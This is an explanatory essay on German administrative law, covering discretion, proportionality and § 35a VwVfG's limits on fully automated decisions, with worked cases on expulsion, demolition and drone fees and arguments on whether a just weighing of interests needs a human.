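# Must a Human Weigh the Interests? Automation and the Just Administrative Decision in German Law and Similar Systems

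## What weighing interests means in an administrative decision

Weighing interests (*Abwägung*) means deciding which of several legally relevant interests prevails in a given case, and how far. An immigration office does this when it considers whether a convicted man must leave the country where his child lives, as does a building authority when it considers whether a house must be demolished. German law generally bars the full automation of decisions in which the authority has a choice of this kind, and one reason lawyers give is that a just weighing needs a human. Assessing that reason requires knowing where in a decision the weighing happens, who checks it and what counts as an error.

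### The administrative act

Most decisions that German authorities address to individuals, such as tax assessments and building permits, are administrative acts (*Verwaltungsakte*), binding decisions by which an authority settles an individual case under public law. The Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG) of 1976 defines the term in § 35. The English wording in the Federal Administrative Court of Germany's *New elements in the organisation and functioning of the Public Administration* (2026) covers every "order, decision or other sovereign measure" by which an authority settles a single case with direct legal effect on someone outside the administration. The court points out that the act must come from an authority, but not necessarily from a civil servant. For example, a district chimney sweep, a private person with delegated powers, can issue a binding certificate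 for a heating appliance.

According to Universität Greifswald's *Die Lehre vom Verwaltungsakt*, whether a measure counts as an administrative act determines which kind of lawsuit a citizen must bring: one to have an act annulled, another to make the authority issue one. The classification also determines the procedure the authority must follow. An administrative act that nobody challenges in time becomes final, even if it was wrong.

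Germany's states have their own procedure acts, but these largely copy the federal Act or refer to it, as the federal interior ministry (BMI) notes in *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976). The federal section numbers are therefore adequate for the whole country, with some exceptions on automation.

### Conditions and consequences

A typical norm of administrative law has an if-then form. The official first establishes whether its conditions are met, which requires both facts and interpretation, and then determines the legal consequence. The official can have room for judgement at either step, and German lawyers use a different name for it at each.

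In a bound decision (*gebundene Entscheidung*), the law fixes the result once the conditions are met. For example, if a person owes the public broadcasting fee and has not paid it, the authority must issue a notice demanding payment and cannot drop the matter out of sympathy. Words such as "must" or "may not" usually mark a norm of this type.

Discretion (*Ermessen*) is the authority's legal power to choose whether to act, or which of several lawful measures to take. *Ermessen der Verwaltung* (Mohr Siebeck, 2025), a supplement to a textbook on administrative law, stresses that discretion concerns only the legal consequence. The standard example is the general clause in the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia. It lets the police decide, when faced with a danger, whether to step in, by what means and against whom, as long as they take only "necessary measures".

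Statutes usually grant discretion with the word "may" (*kann*), though the wording is only an indication. Under a "should" rule (*Soll-Vorschrift*), the authority must follow the result the statute prescribes except in atypical cases. Sometimes the circumstances leave only one lawful choice, which lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. For instance, an authority normally has discretion over whether to permit the use of a public street for a special purpose, but during an election campaign it must as a rule allow the parties to put up their posters, because the constitution protects parties and elections.

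The courts have also developed the more contested concept of "intended" discretion. The norm contains an open "may", but the courts treat one outcome as normal and accept departures only in exceptional cases. In a normal case, the result of the weighing is therefore fixed in advance, and the authority need not explain it. Most academic writers reject the idea, according to Mohr Siebeck. Their objection is understandable, because the concept turns a power to choose into something close to a bound decision without any change to the statute.

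The conditions in a statute are difficult to apply mainly because of indeterminate legal concepts, which are terms that need evaluation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of German law on automated administration, give the example of an "überwiegendes öffentliches Interesse", an overriding public interest. Such a term can require an official to weigh interests even in a bound decision, where the authority has no discretion. Suppose a statute obliges an authority to permit changes to a listed building whenever an overriding public interest requires them. The authority must grant the permit if this condition is met, but to find out whether it is, an official has to make a difficult comparison between the public benefit of, say, a lift for disabled visitors and the damage to a staircase from 1740.

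Courts normally review the application of an indeterminate concept in full. If the judges think there is no overriding public interest, their view replaces the authority's. In exceptional cases, the authority has a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), which is room to judge whether a legal condition is met, and the courts review that judgment only in part. Examination marks are the standard example. A court can check whether the examiners followed the procedure and worked from the right facts, but it will not mark the essay again, partly because the judges have not read the other candidates' papers.

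Hufen, in *Ermessen und unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff*, traces both kinds of open norm, discretion and the indeterminate concept, to the legislature's inability to foresee every situation that needs regulating. Both leave part of the work to whoever handles the individual case.

In planning decisions, an authority reconciles aims instead of applying an if-then rule. A municipality drawing up a development plan, for example, has to reconcile housing, jobs, clean air and the interests of existing owners on a particular piece of land. Under § 1 of the Federal Building Code, it must weigh the public and private interests against each other "justly" (*gerecht*). If the only free site for 200 flats lies next to a noisy sawmill, no condition in the Code determines whether the flats go there, how large the gap must be or who pays for a noise barrier. The development plan is a local by-law, not an administrative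 act, but the approval of a new motorway is one, and it requires the same kind of weighing on a larger scale.

### What § 40 requires, and how discretion goes wrong

Under the current wording of § 40 VwVfG, reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 40 VwVfG*, an authority with discretion must exercise it in line with the purpose of the power and within its legal limits. The limits rule out certain results. The purpose governs the reasons, so a result well within the limits can still be unlawful if the official reached it on the wrong grounds.

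German administrative courts normally examine a case in full, as the Federal Administrative Court of Germany explains, but § 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure limits their review of discretionary decisions. They may check only whether the authority overstepped the legal limits of its discretion or used it in a way that does not fit its purpose. As Markard explains to students in *Ermessen und Ermessensfehler*, judges do not substitute their own discretion for the authority's.

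Mohr Siebeck's *Ermessensfehler* (2025) sorts the errors into three types:

- **Discretion not used** (*Ermessensnichtgebrauch*). The authority had a choice and made none. Typically the official wrongly believed that instructions from some other body settled the matter.
- **Discretion exceeded** (*Ermessensüberschreitung*). The authority chose a consequence for which the norm does not provide, or one outside the range that it allows. A fee of €600 under a norm with a ceiling of €500 would be a plain case. The limits can also come from the constitution, above all from fundamental rights and the principle of proportionality.
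- **Discretion misused** (*Ermessensfehlgebrauch*). The authority saw its choice and kept within the range, but went wrong in the reasoning. It overlooked a relevant fact, relied on an improper consideration or gave some aspect the wrong weight. A public employer may move a civil servant to another post, for example, but not in order to punish him.

A court therefore needs to see the reasons as well as the result. Under § 39 VwVfG, the written grounds for a discretionary decision should show the considerations the authority relied on. An authority that cannot show it considered an alternative risks losing in court, even if it ordered the right thing.

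Any of the three errors makes the act unlawful. If the citizen challenges a burden such as an order or a ban, the court will generally annul it. If the citizen wants something from the authority, such as a permit, the court usually sends the case back with its legal view, and the authority must decide again. The authority may refuse again on better grounds. The court can settle the matter itself only where discretion has shrunk to zero.

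### Proportionality

Proportionality is the most important of the constitutional limits, and German lawyers test it in a fixed order. For example, an inspector might find that the extractor duct in a restaurant kitchen is a fire risk and consider closing the restaurant.

1. *Legitimate aim.* The measure must serve a purpose that the state may pursue. Preventing fires is one, while helping the restaurant next door is not.
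2. *Suitability.* The measure must at least advance that aim. Closing the kitchen does.
3. *Necessity.* There must be no milder measure that works equally well. If a ban on the deep fryer removes the danger just as reliably until the owner has repaired the duct, full closure is unlawful.
4. *Appropriateness*, or proportionality in the narrow sense. The burden on the person affected must not be out of proportion to the gain for the public.

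Weighing in the proper sense happens at the fourth step. The earlier steps are not mechanical, because someone has to predict how well the fryer ban will work, but they depend mostly on facts and forecasts. At the fourth step, the facts may all be agreed, but the authority must still decide how much lost income, over how many weeks, is acceptable for a given reduction in the risk of fire. Lost income and fire risk have no common unit, and part of the case for human judgement rests on doubt that rules written in advance can capture such a comparison.

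Under this test, judges decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, because that is a question of law. But several measures may be proportionate. The inspector could perhaps ban the fryer, limit opening hours or require a fire watch. The authority chooses among these, and a court will interfere only if the reasons are defective. People use the word "weighing" both for judging proportionality and for choosing among proportionate measures, although a court can declare the result of the first wrong, and the second may have several right answers. A machine that kept within the limits of proportionality would still have to make that choice.

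### Two cases

Two examples make this more concrete. Both are simplified, and both are open.

A foreign national has lived in Germany for many years and helps to bring up his young child there. A criminal court has convicted him of a serious offence, and the immigration authority is considering expulsion (*Ausweisung*).

Expulsion is an administrative act that ends a right of residence, while deportation is the physical enforcement of the duty to leave. The purpose of expulsion is to avert danger rather than to punish. The authority must combine it with a ban on entry and residence, so the man could not come back to visit. *Rechtsrahmen für Ausweisungen ohne vorherige strafrechtliche Verurteilung* (2024), a paper by the research service of the German parliament, sets out the law as of July 2024. Under § 53 of the Residence Act, if a foreigner's stay endangers public safety or other major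 interests, the authority weighs all the circumstances of the individual case and expels the foreigner if the public interest in departure prevails.

On the side of departure are:

- the protection of the public from further offences, which depends on how serious the first one was and how likely another is;
- the state's interest in public order more generally.

On the side of staying are:

- the length of his residence;
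- his personal and economic ties in Germany, compared with those in his country of origin;
- the consequences for his child and any partner;
- whatever can be said for his conduct apart from the offence.

The statute gives some guidance on weight. One catalogue lists situations in which the interest in expulsion is "serious" or "particularly serious", and a second does the same for the interest in staying. Neither list is exhaustive, and the lists alone do not determine the result. If the offence and the tie to the child both rank as "particularly serious", the catalogues give neither interest priority, and someone still has to consider the details of the offence and the child's situation.

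The basic rule makes the weighing of interests a condition of expulsion and does not use the word "may", so the authority must expel once the public interest prevails. This is a bound decision, as defined above, and courts review it in full, even though it requires as open a weighing as any in administrative law. The Foreigners Act in force until the end of 2004 dealt with the same human conflict but classified the decisions differently, dividing expulsions into mandatory, regular and discretionary ones. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court found that scheme broadly adequate to secure proportionality.

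Such decisions are not rare. German authorities issued 29,904 expulsion orders between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, including 8,145 in 2023 and 9,340 in 2024, according to government figures in the Bundestag's *29.904 Ausweisungsverfügungen von 2023 bis Mitte 2026* (2026).

An owner has built a small house on the edge of a village without a permit, and the building authority discovers it some years later. The house breaks planning law, so a permit cannot be granted retroactively. Building codes in the German states typically provide that the authority "may" order the removal of an unlawful building if there is no other way to make the situation lawful. The authority therefore has discretion over both whether to act and whether to order the removal of the whole house or only part of it.

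The interests in demolition include:

- the enforcement of building law and the protection of open land;
- fairness towards owners who applied for a permit, received a refusal and did not build;
- the risk that others will copy a successful example;
- the interests of neighbours, if the house affects them.

Against it stand:

- the owner's property and the money in the building, all of which demolition destroys;
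- the fact that the house may be somebody's home;
- any reliance on the authority's behaviour, if officials knew of the house for years and did nothing;
- equal treatment, if similar houses nearby have been left alone.

A court reviewing the demolition order would check whether the authority recognised that it had a choice, considered partial removal, took account of the neighbouring houses and kept the burden proportionate. The court would not decide whether it would have ordered the demolition itself. Two building authorities with the same file could therefore come to different decisions, and both could be lawful.

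### Three kinds of automated system

How a machine could contribute to either case depends on its type. A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote in advance, so the same input gives the same output and an official can trace every step. A system that learns from data finds statistical patterns in earlier cases and uses them to classify new cases or to predict, for example, the likelihood of another offence. A language model is a learning system trained on very large amounts of text. It generates text on request, such as a summary of the file or a complete draft decision with reasons.

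Parycek and Siegel (2024), in *Von der Digitalisierung zur Automatisierung des Verwaltungsverfahrens*, treat rule-based and learning systems as separate ways to automate administrative procedure. They mention generative AI, which includes language models, as a technological leap that could change the situation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German authorities still rely primarily on deterministic, rule-based programs in making decisions. That may change, because the federal government has introduced a bill to widen the use of AI in the migration administration (Deutscher Bundestag, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, 2026).

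The law attaches more importance to whether a decision is partly or fully automated, regardless of the technology used. A decision is partly automated if a machine helps to prepare or produce it and an official adopts it, and fully automated if no official acts in the individual case.

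## Which decisions German law allows to be automated

German authorities may use software at almost any step of a procedure, as long as an official adopts the result. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see no strong legal barriers to programs that gather information, make forecasts or suggest an outcome. The law becomes strict once no official acts in the individual case. The federal legislature addressed such cases in 2016 by adding § 35a to the Administrative Procedure Act, with effect from 2017. The section, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic devices if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

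### The conditions one by one

The permission has to come from a legal provision for the field in question, such as a statute on road traffic or an ordinance on aviation, and not from § 35a itself. Even if the head of a registration office is convinced that her procedure is ideal for automation, she cannot automate it until a lawmaker has agreed. The lawmaker therefore has to consider whether the procedure is suitable and check it against Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

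Even when the law permits automation, a decision can be automated only if the authority has no discretion. This excludes decisions under a typical "may" provision, such as an order to demolish a house built without a permit.

A decision also cannot be fully automated if the authority has a margin of appreciation, as it does when grading an examination essay. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think examiners can fully automate multiple-choice tests. Examiners use their judgement when they settle the questions and the right answers, and counting the crosses afterwards requires none.

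Few procedures have met all the conditions so far. The main examples in force are the broadcasting contribution and vehicle registration. Since 2020, the states' treaty on the contribution has allowed the broadcasters to issue payment notices without an official. Car owners can register a vehicle online under the Road Traffic Act and its accompanying ordinance. In both procedures, the program checks plain facts, such as whether a household already pays or a car is insured, and the law determines the result. The statutes on electrical equipment, batteries and federal travel expenses also contain provisions on automated acts.

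### What the legislature wanted in 2016

The rule entered the general Act through a reform of tax law. Germany has three codes of administrative procedure because the finance and social ministries insisted on keeping their own when the general Act was being drafted. The legislature tries to keep the three consistent. In 2016 it passed an act to modernise tax procedure so that tax offices could assess taxes entirely by computer, and at the same time it added matching provisions to the other two codes.

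The explanation for § 35a is in the committee report on that act, Bundestag paper 18/8434. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer summarise four aims from it.

First, the section confirms that fully automated administrative acts exist. Some lawyers had doubted this because an administrative act traditionally contains a declaration of intent, and nobody forms an intention when a program runs. Others replied that German law already had acts without such an intention. Under § 42a VwVfG, some permits come into existence when a deadline passes without an official decision.

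The second aim was to keep full automation confined to cases with neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, and to warn against using it elsewhere. The third was to have the legislature alone, not the administration, decide which procedures are suitable. The fourth was to protect the legislature's freedom to make that choice.

In this summary, none of the aims explains why weighing needs a human. The second describes the limit, and the rest concern legal certainty and the division of labour between the legislature and the authorities. Commentators give most of the reasons for the limit. On one reading, the legislature wanted to restrict full automation to situations that computers can manage easily and courts can review in full. The constitutional lawyer Hanno Kube comes closer to the argument from justice. He thinks tax law suits automation because so many of its measures are routine.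 But a police measure, he argues, can severely restrict a person's freedom, so someone has to analyse the particular situation for the result to be fair to the individual.

These reasons lead to different limits on automation. If the concern is what computers can do, the limit should move as software improves. Fairness to the individual would instead call for a test of whether a decision involves weighing interests, which § 35a does not contain.

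Judicial review is the reason for the rule that best fits its wording, because discretion and the margin of appreciation are exactly the two situations in which German courts hold back. When a program gets an ordinary bound decision wrong, a judge can replace the result, so the person affected can still obtain a full human assessment. If a program exercised discretion, the court would check only the limits of that discretion and the reasons given, and possibly no human with full power to decide would ever weigh the interests. An objection could bring the case back to an official, but several states have largely abolished the objection procedure. This is a respectable reason for the rule, but judicial review helps only people who go to court in time.

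### Tax, social benefits and Bavaria

The legislature passed more permissive provisions alongside § 35a. Under § 155(4) of the Tax Code, tax offices may make or change an assessment exclusively by automated means unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. § 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code applies the same test to administrative acts on social benefits. Neither provision requires a further permission for the particular field or expressly excludes discretion.

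Under § 35a, the type of decision determines in advance whether a program may issue it, whereas under the tax and social codes a person or program must pick out the individual cases that need an official. For example, a student grants office could let a program approve ordinary applications and have an official handle one from a student who has broken off contact with her parents.

Tax offices use a risk management program that flags unusual returns for an official to check, according to confidential criteria. Officials also check other returns at random. Taxpayers can take their own return out of the automatic procedure by entering further information in a special field. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider the wording of the tax and social codes more adaptable than § 35a, because what counts as a reason to involve an official can change with the technology.

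The Tax Code even allows some discretionary decisions to be automated. A tax office may attach ancillary clauses to an automated assessment if a finance ministry has ordered this in a general instruction. The decision to attach such a clause is often discretionary, and the ministry exercises that discretion for all cases at once by issuing the instruction.

Seven states, including North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg, have provisions identical to § 35a. Article 5 of Bavaria's 2022 Digital Act, by contrast, contains none of the restrictions in § 35a. Instead, authorities must regularly check their decision-making algorithms for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. An authority with a fully automated procedure must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, and make the contact details easy to find.

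Therefore, not all German administrative law expressly excludes discretionary decisions from automation. Two of the three federal codes contain no such exclusion, and neither does the law of Bavaria, the largest state by area. Authorities acting under these laws must still follow the law on discretion, so a Bavarian program that ignored a relevant interest would produce an unlawful act. But no separate rule requires an official to weigh that interest.

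### Facts the program would miss

A German authority has to investigate the facts of a case on its own initiative, including those that favour the citizen. A program checks only what its designers provided for. The legislature therefore added a sentence to § 24(1) VwVfG when it created § 35a. Under that sentence, an authority that uses automatic devices to issue administrative acts must take account of factual information from the person concerned that is significant for the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not have picked up.

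Suppose a woman receives a notice for the broadcasting contribution although she has moved in with someone who already pays. Only one contribution is due per dwelling. If the online form has no box for this and she explains it in a letter, the broadcaster cannot disregard the letter just because its program does not process letters.

The sentence matters more because automated procedures offer fewer of the usual safeguards. Since 1976 the Act has allowed authorities to omit the hearing and, in some circumstances, the written reasons when they issue acts with the help of automatic devices. Without the duty in § 24, a citizen might get no hearing, no reasons and no place on the form to state the fact that mattered. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report criticism of both exceptions. One leading commentary treats the exception for reasons as dead law, since modern software can easily produce them.

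The duty covers facts that could affect the decision, so an authority need not deal with everything a person writes. Unlike the Tax Code, the general Act does not prescribe a special field or any other route by which the information must reach an official. The duty also concerns only facts, which may not be enough to determine the decision. In the contribution case, the missing fact is enough, because if the partner pays, the woman does not have to. In an expulsion case, somebody must still weigh the news that a man's daughter has fallen ill against other considerations.

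### The drone registration fee

People and organisations that operate drones have to register with the Federal Aviation Office (*Luftfahrt-Bundesamt*) and pay a fee. In 2024 the federal transport ministry (*Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr*) wanted a program to handle both the registration and the fee notice, but § 35a was an obstacle because of a difference of €30. The ministry explained the problem in a draft ordinance, the *Verordnung zur Einführung automatisierter Verwaltungsakte im Anwendungsbereich der Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2019/947* (2024).

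A parallel amendment to the Aviation Act would supply the necessary permission. This was not enough for the fee notices, because the schedule of fees contained a range, which for legal persons, such as companies, ran from €20 to €50. Choosing a figure within a range is an exercise of discretion, so § 35a ruled out a fully automated notice.

In practice, the Aviation Office already set fees by an internal scale instead of choosing within the range, and it charged every legal person €50. The draft replaced the range with fixed fees of €20 for individuals and €50 for legal persons, plus €5 for each member registered through an air sports association. The fee notice would become a bound decision, one that involves no discretion, so a program could issue it. The ministry said the change would not raise fees because it only moved the internal scale into the ordinance.

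A company would thus pay the same €50 under either version, though only the old one required an official. The change would still be more than a formality, for two reasons. The Aviation Office could alter its internal scale by itself, whereas the ordinance is public and can be changed only with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. The fixed fee also rules out exceptions. Under the range, a tiny charity with one drone could have argued that its case was unusual and that €20 was enough, and the office would have had to consider the argument.

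The ministry had already removed the weighing of interests, so the program would have none to take over. With only €30 at stake, little is lost. The same technique would do more harm if a legislature applied it to demolition orders by replacing "may order removal" with "must order removal".

The draft also covered certificates of competence for drone pilots. A program could issue these too, but pilots would have the right to state their case and to have an official decide. The ministry estimated that the whole package would save citizens 12,000 hours a year and businesses about €110,000 a year. Applicants could expect a result within minutes.

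### Weighing without discretion

A fee range of €30 was enough to require an official to make the decision. The rule that excluded this decision from automation does not cover expulsion, which can separate a father from his child.

The reason is that expulsion is legally classified as a bound decision, with neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Until the end of 2015, the Residence Act still left some expulsions to the authority's discretion. That changed when a reform replaced the different tiers with the present § 53.

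A program could check many entries in the two catalogues of interests, §§ 54 and 55, against a register. The interest in expulsion is "particularly serious" if the person has received a prison sentence of at least two years for an intentional offence. The interest in staying is particularly serious if the person has a settlement permit and five years of lawful residence, or exercises custody of a German minor. For a man with such a sentence and custody of such a child, the program would find particularly serious interests on both sides, and the rest of the decision would consist of weighing them against each other.

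Read literally, § 35a would allow a program to decide this as well if the Bundestag passed a provision permitting the full automation of expulsions. The lack of such a provision is the only obstacle in the section, since its exclusion of decisions involving discretion or a margin of appreciation would not apply. The government does not plan this change. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved AI support for asylum, visa and residence cases but left the final decision to a human, as reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026).

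German lawyers disagree about whether § 35a should exclude such decisions anyway. In a 2018 article, Mario Martini and David Nink argued that some terms that lead to a bound decision, such as "overriding public interest", are beyond an algorithm's abilities. Annette Guckelberger reads § 35a as requiring that the measure be simple as well as free of discretion. Other scholars list acts that they consider certainly unsuitable for automation, including those that require a balancing of interests, such as planning decisions, and those in which third parties or other authorities must take part.

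Markus Ludwigs and Annika Velling object that nothing in the legislative history supports such a broad exclusion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer concede the point with evident regret. The wording also favours the narrow reading. The distinction between discretion, the margin of appreciation and the indeterminate legal concept is basic to German law, so the legislature probably left out the third on purpose when it named the first two. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr also assumed the narrow reading in the drone case, where it paraphrased § 35a as permitting the automation of bound decisions.

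The broad reading also creates practical problems. Almost every statute contains some term that needs evaluation. Even the broadcasting contribution depends on what counts as a dwelling, which is not always obvious in a student hall or a care home. If any need for evaluation excluded automation, very little could be automated, and if only a substantial need did, authorities would have to guess how much a court would tolerate. The technical part of the argument also becomes outdated quickly. In 2018, an algorithm in German administration was typically a set of fixed rules, whereas a language model can at least produce a reasoned answer about an overriding public interest, though the answer may not be a good one.

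The narrow reading is therefore better law, although the broad one fits better with the idea that weighing needs a human. How much the choice matters in practice depends on how lawmakers word their permissions. A permission for "registration of vehicles" raises few problems. A permission for all decisions on the broadcasting contribution would also cover requests for exemption in cases of special hardship, which are bound decisions too but require somebody to judge what hardship is.

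### Discretion with nothing to weigh

The opposite mismatch occurs when the statute grants discretion but the circumstances leave only one lawful result. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the view that full automation may then be lawful. The wording of § 35a allows this, because it requires that no discretion "exists", and discretion that has been reduced to zero arguably no longer exists.

It can be hard to know when discretion has shrunk to a single answer. In some fields a rule can describe the situation in advance. With election posters, a program could grant ordinary requests and pass on to an official any request for a poster that would block the view at a junction. More often, discretion shrinks because of something peculiar to the case. A building authority can normally choose whether to act against a dilapidated house, but it must act if the wall is about to fall on a playground.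 Someone has to have looked at the alternatives to recognise that only one answer is left, so an authority could not safely hand such cases to a program merely because, with hindsight, there was nothing to decide.

Self-binding guidelines lie in between. An authority uses these internal rules to fix in advance how it will exercise its discretion, and equal treatment then obliges it to follow them unless it has a good reason not to. In a typical case, the official applies the guideline much as a program would. But discretion remains, because the official must notice atypical cases and treat them differently. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call automation on this basis a borderline case. The transport ministry seems not to have wanted to rely on it for the drone fee. The Aviation Office's guideline already produced a fee of €50 every time, but the ministry still considered it necessary to amend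 the schedule of fees.

Road traffic is an awkward precedent for automating discretionary decisions. Red lights and electronic motorway speed limits are legally administrative acts addressed to everyone who approaches them. Algorithms now adjust some of these speed limits in real time. Traffic authorities generally have discretion over whether to restrict traffic, but they exercise it when they decide how the system should respond to congestion or fog, not each time a limit changes. Whether this approach could extend to decisions about individuals is part of the wider debate about programming discretion in advance.

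The table sorts the cases by what § 35a requires and by whether there is anything to weigh.

| Decision | Legal type | Is there anything to weigh? | Does § 35a allow full automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary broadcasting contribution notice | Bound | Hardly | Yes, and a permission is in force |
| Exemption for special hardship | Bound | Yes | Disputed, even with a permission |
| Expulsion | Bound | Yes, almost nothing else | Not at present, as no permission exists; disputed if there were one |
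| Drone fee of €20 to €50 | Discretionary | In theory; the internal scale always gave €50 | No, according to the ministry |
| Drone fee fixed at €50 | Bound | No | Yes, with a permission |
| Discretion reduced to zero | Discretionary in form | No, once someone has established this | Possibly, with a permission |
| Demolition of an unpermitted house | Discretionary | Yes | No |
| Mark for an examination essay | Margin of appreciation | Yes | No |

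The legal line and the need for weighing match in the top and bottom rows of the table. In the rows between, § 35a can rule out automating a decision that everyone makes the same way and leave open automating one that consists of weighing. Anyone who defends the section because weighing needs a human must therefore accept that it is only a rough proxy for whether a decision needs weighing. It can still be useful, because an authority can usually tell from the statute whether it has discretion, while it could argue for years about how much weighing a decision involves.

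### Breach and departure by special statute

An authority that automates a bound decision without the necessary permission acts unlawfully, but according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer the resulting decision is not normally void. This matters to the citizen because a void act never has any effect, whereas a merely unlawful one can become final.

Scholars treat the missing permission as a procedural error. The authority cannot cure it, because it is not among the curable errors listed in § 45 VwVfG. It would have to open new proceedings and issue a new act. Under § 46, however, a citizen cannot have an act annulled because of a procedural error that obviously made no difference to the result. The amount of a contribution notice is the same whether a person or a machine calculates it. A citizen who proves that the broadcaster had no right to automate the notice may therefore still have to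 pay.

The problem is more serious if a program issues an act that required discretion or a margin of appreciation. Suppose a building authority's software sends out a demolition order and no official has seen the file. The order breaches § 35a and is also defective in substance, because nobody at the authority has made the choice that the building code calls for. It may even be void under § 44, but that generally requires a particularly serious and obvious defect, and this one may not be obvious. An act produced with the help of automatic devices does not need a signature or an official's name, so the owner may be unable to tell from the letter whether anyone decided the case.

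These consequences bind the legislature less than they bind the authorities. More specific federal rules take precedence over the Administrative Procedure Act, so the Bundestag could pass a statute allowing a discretionary decision in a particular field to be fully automated despite § 35a. Only the constitution or EU law could invalidate that statute. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer therefore describe § 35a as primarily a means of limiting and cautioning the legislature. For drones, the ministry chose to remove the discretion. It could instead have proposed an explicit exception, but it would then have had to explain why a program should choose the fee.

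The rule against automating discretionary decisions stops authorities from doing so on their own initiative, but a simple majority in the Bundestag can remove the rule.

### Reform plans

On 1 October 2025 the federal Cabinet adopted the *Modernisierungsagenda*, a programme for modernising the state published by the digital ministry (BMDS, 2025). One of its flagship projects would amend the Administrative Procedure Act to make it easier to use AI, including by creating a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts.

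The short announcement leaves open what the new legal basis would change. § 35a already recognises such acts, so the new basis would presumably have to do more. It could be a general permission like the one in the Social Code, which would mostly save legislative work because each field would no longer need its own provision. It could also drop the exclusion of discretion, as Bavaria has done, which would affect who weighs the interests.

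Progress since then has been slower on this point than on others. In December 2025 the federal and state governments agreed on the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, a joint programme of more than 200 measures. In May 2026 the Bundestag passed an act to reduce bureaucracy, the *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, which amends the Administrative Procedure Act on matters such as electronic communication and early public participation. It changes none of the sections between § 26 and § 37, so § 35a stayed as it was.

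According to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), the interior ministry was preparing a second bill, a separate act on the development of the Administrative Procedure Act. It hoped to bring the bill to the Cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. The main item in the progress report's description of the bill was deemed approval, under which a permit counts as granted if the authority does not respond in time. When the ministry's draft became public in November, *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) also led with deemed approval for businesses after three months.

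The Cabinet approved the reform on 9 December 2026. The news agency report and the Rhein-Zeitung article, both titled *Kabinett beschließt Regel gegen bürokratische Langsamkeit* (2026), present it as a measure against delay. It remains unclear whether the reform also contains the promised basis for fully automated acts. Parliament has not yet changed § 35a, so the conditions of 2016 still apply.

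Under deemed approval, a permit counts as granted if the authority stays silent for three months, so neither an official nor a machine has weighed anything. If the reform extended to permits that require a balancing of interests, the legislature would be accepting approvals without any weighing for the sake of speed, while § 35a would still exclude a program designed to weigh those interests. However, deemed approval favours the applicant, while neighbours and the general public bear the risk.

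Any new federal rule would also take time to reach the states. The federation and the states usually change their procedure acts in parallel and coordinate major amendments beforehand, as a committee explained in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026).

The plans for migration are further along. The interior ministry's draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), dates from June 2026. The Cabinet decision followed in July, and the bill has since gone to the Bundestag. The bill covers AI that supports officials, so it does not depend on a change to § 35a. Austria has moved faster on full automation. According to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026), its National Council voted on 23 September 2026 to let authorities issue written decisions without a human, by fixed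 rules or by AI.

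## The argument that weighing needs human judgement

A parliament can allow machines to decide cases, as Austria's has voted to do, but its vote does not make their decisions just. Opponents of such laws often say that a just decision needs a human, without explaining why. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European law had embraced such a right and that American criminal justice was moving toward one, although no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

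For decisions that require weighing, philosophers and lawyers have supplied most of the missing reasons. Put together, they form this argument:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the reasons that may matter in a case.
2. The competing interests have no common measure, so no calculation can show which of them prevails.
3. No rule fixes its own correct application. Someone has to recognise that the case falls under it.
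4. Justice in the individual case therefore needs judgement, which here means the ability to reach a well-founded decision where no rule dictates the answer.
5. Therefore, a just weighing needs a human being.

The last step does not follow from the fourth without the further premise that only human beings have judgement. This premise is easy to overlook because, until recently, there was nothing else that might have judgement.

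### Reasons that nobody listed

The first premise goes back to Aristotle. In Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. A lawmaker therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that the rule will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human action rather than to the lawmaker. When the law's general words do not fit a case, equity (*epieikeia*) corrects the law by supplying what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present and known the facts. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

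A program written in advance is general in the same way as a statute, which makes it difficult to design. In *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, the sociologist and former civil servant Niklas Luhmann (1966) pointed out that lawyers are used to deciding cases that have already happened. A lawyer who helps to plan an automated procedure must imagine every possible future case as if it were a past one. Luhmann also warned that simplifying the individual steps of a decision makes the system as a whole more complicated.

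The man in the expulsion case might once have given evidence against a gang whose members now live in the country he would return to, or his son might have severe autism and let only his father feed him. Designers could add a field for each fact once they had thought of it, but the next file would contain one they had not thought of. An official can consider both facts, since § 53 of the Residence Act covers all the circumstances.

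A complete list of relevant facts would not be enough, because one fact can change how much another matters. *Brute balancing, proportionality and meta-weighing of reasons* distinguishes conditions that create or cancel a reason from conditions that strengthen or weaken it. For example, 20 years of residence normally count in favour of letting a man stay. They count for less if he spent them under a false name, unless he took the name to escape persecution. A scoring system that gives each fact a fixed number of points cannot represent this. A program could treat every combination separately, but 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

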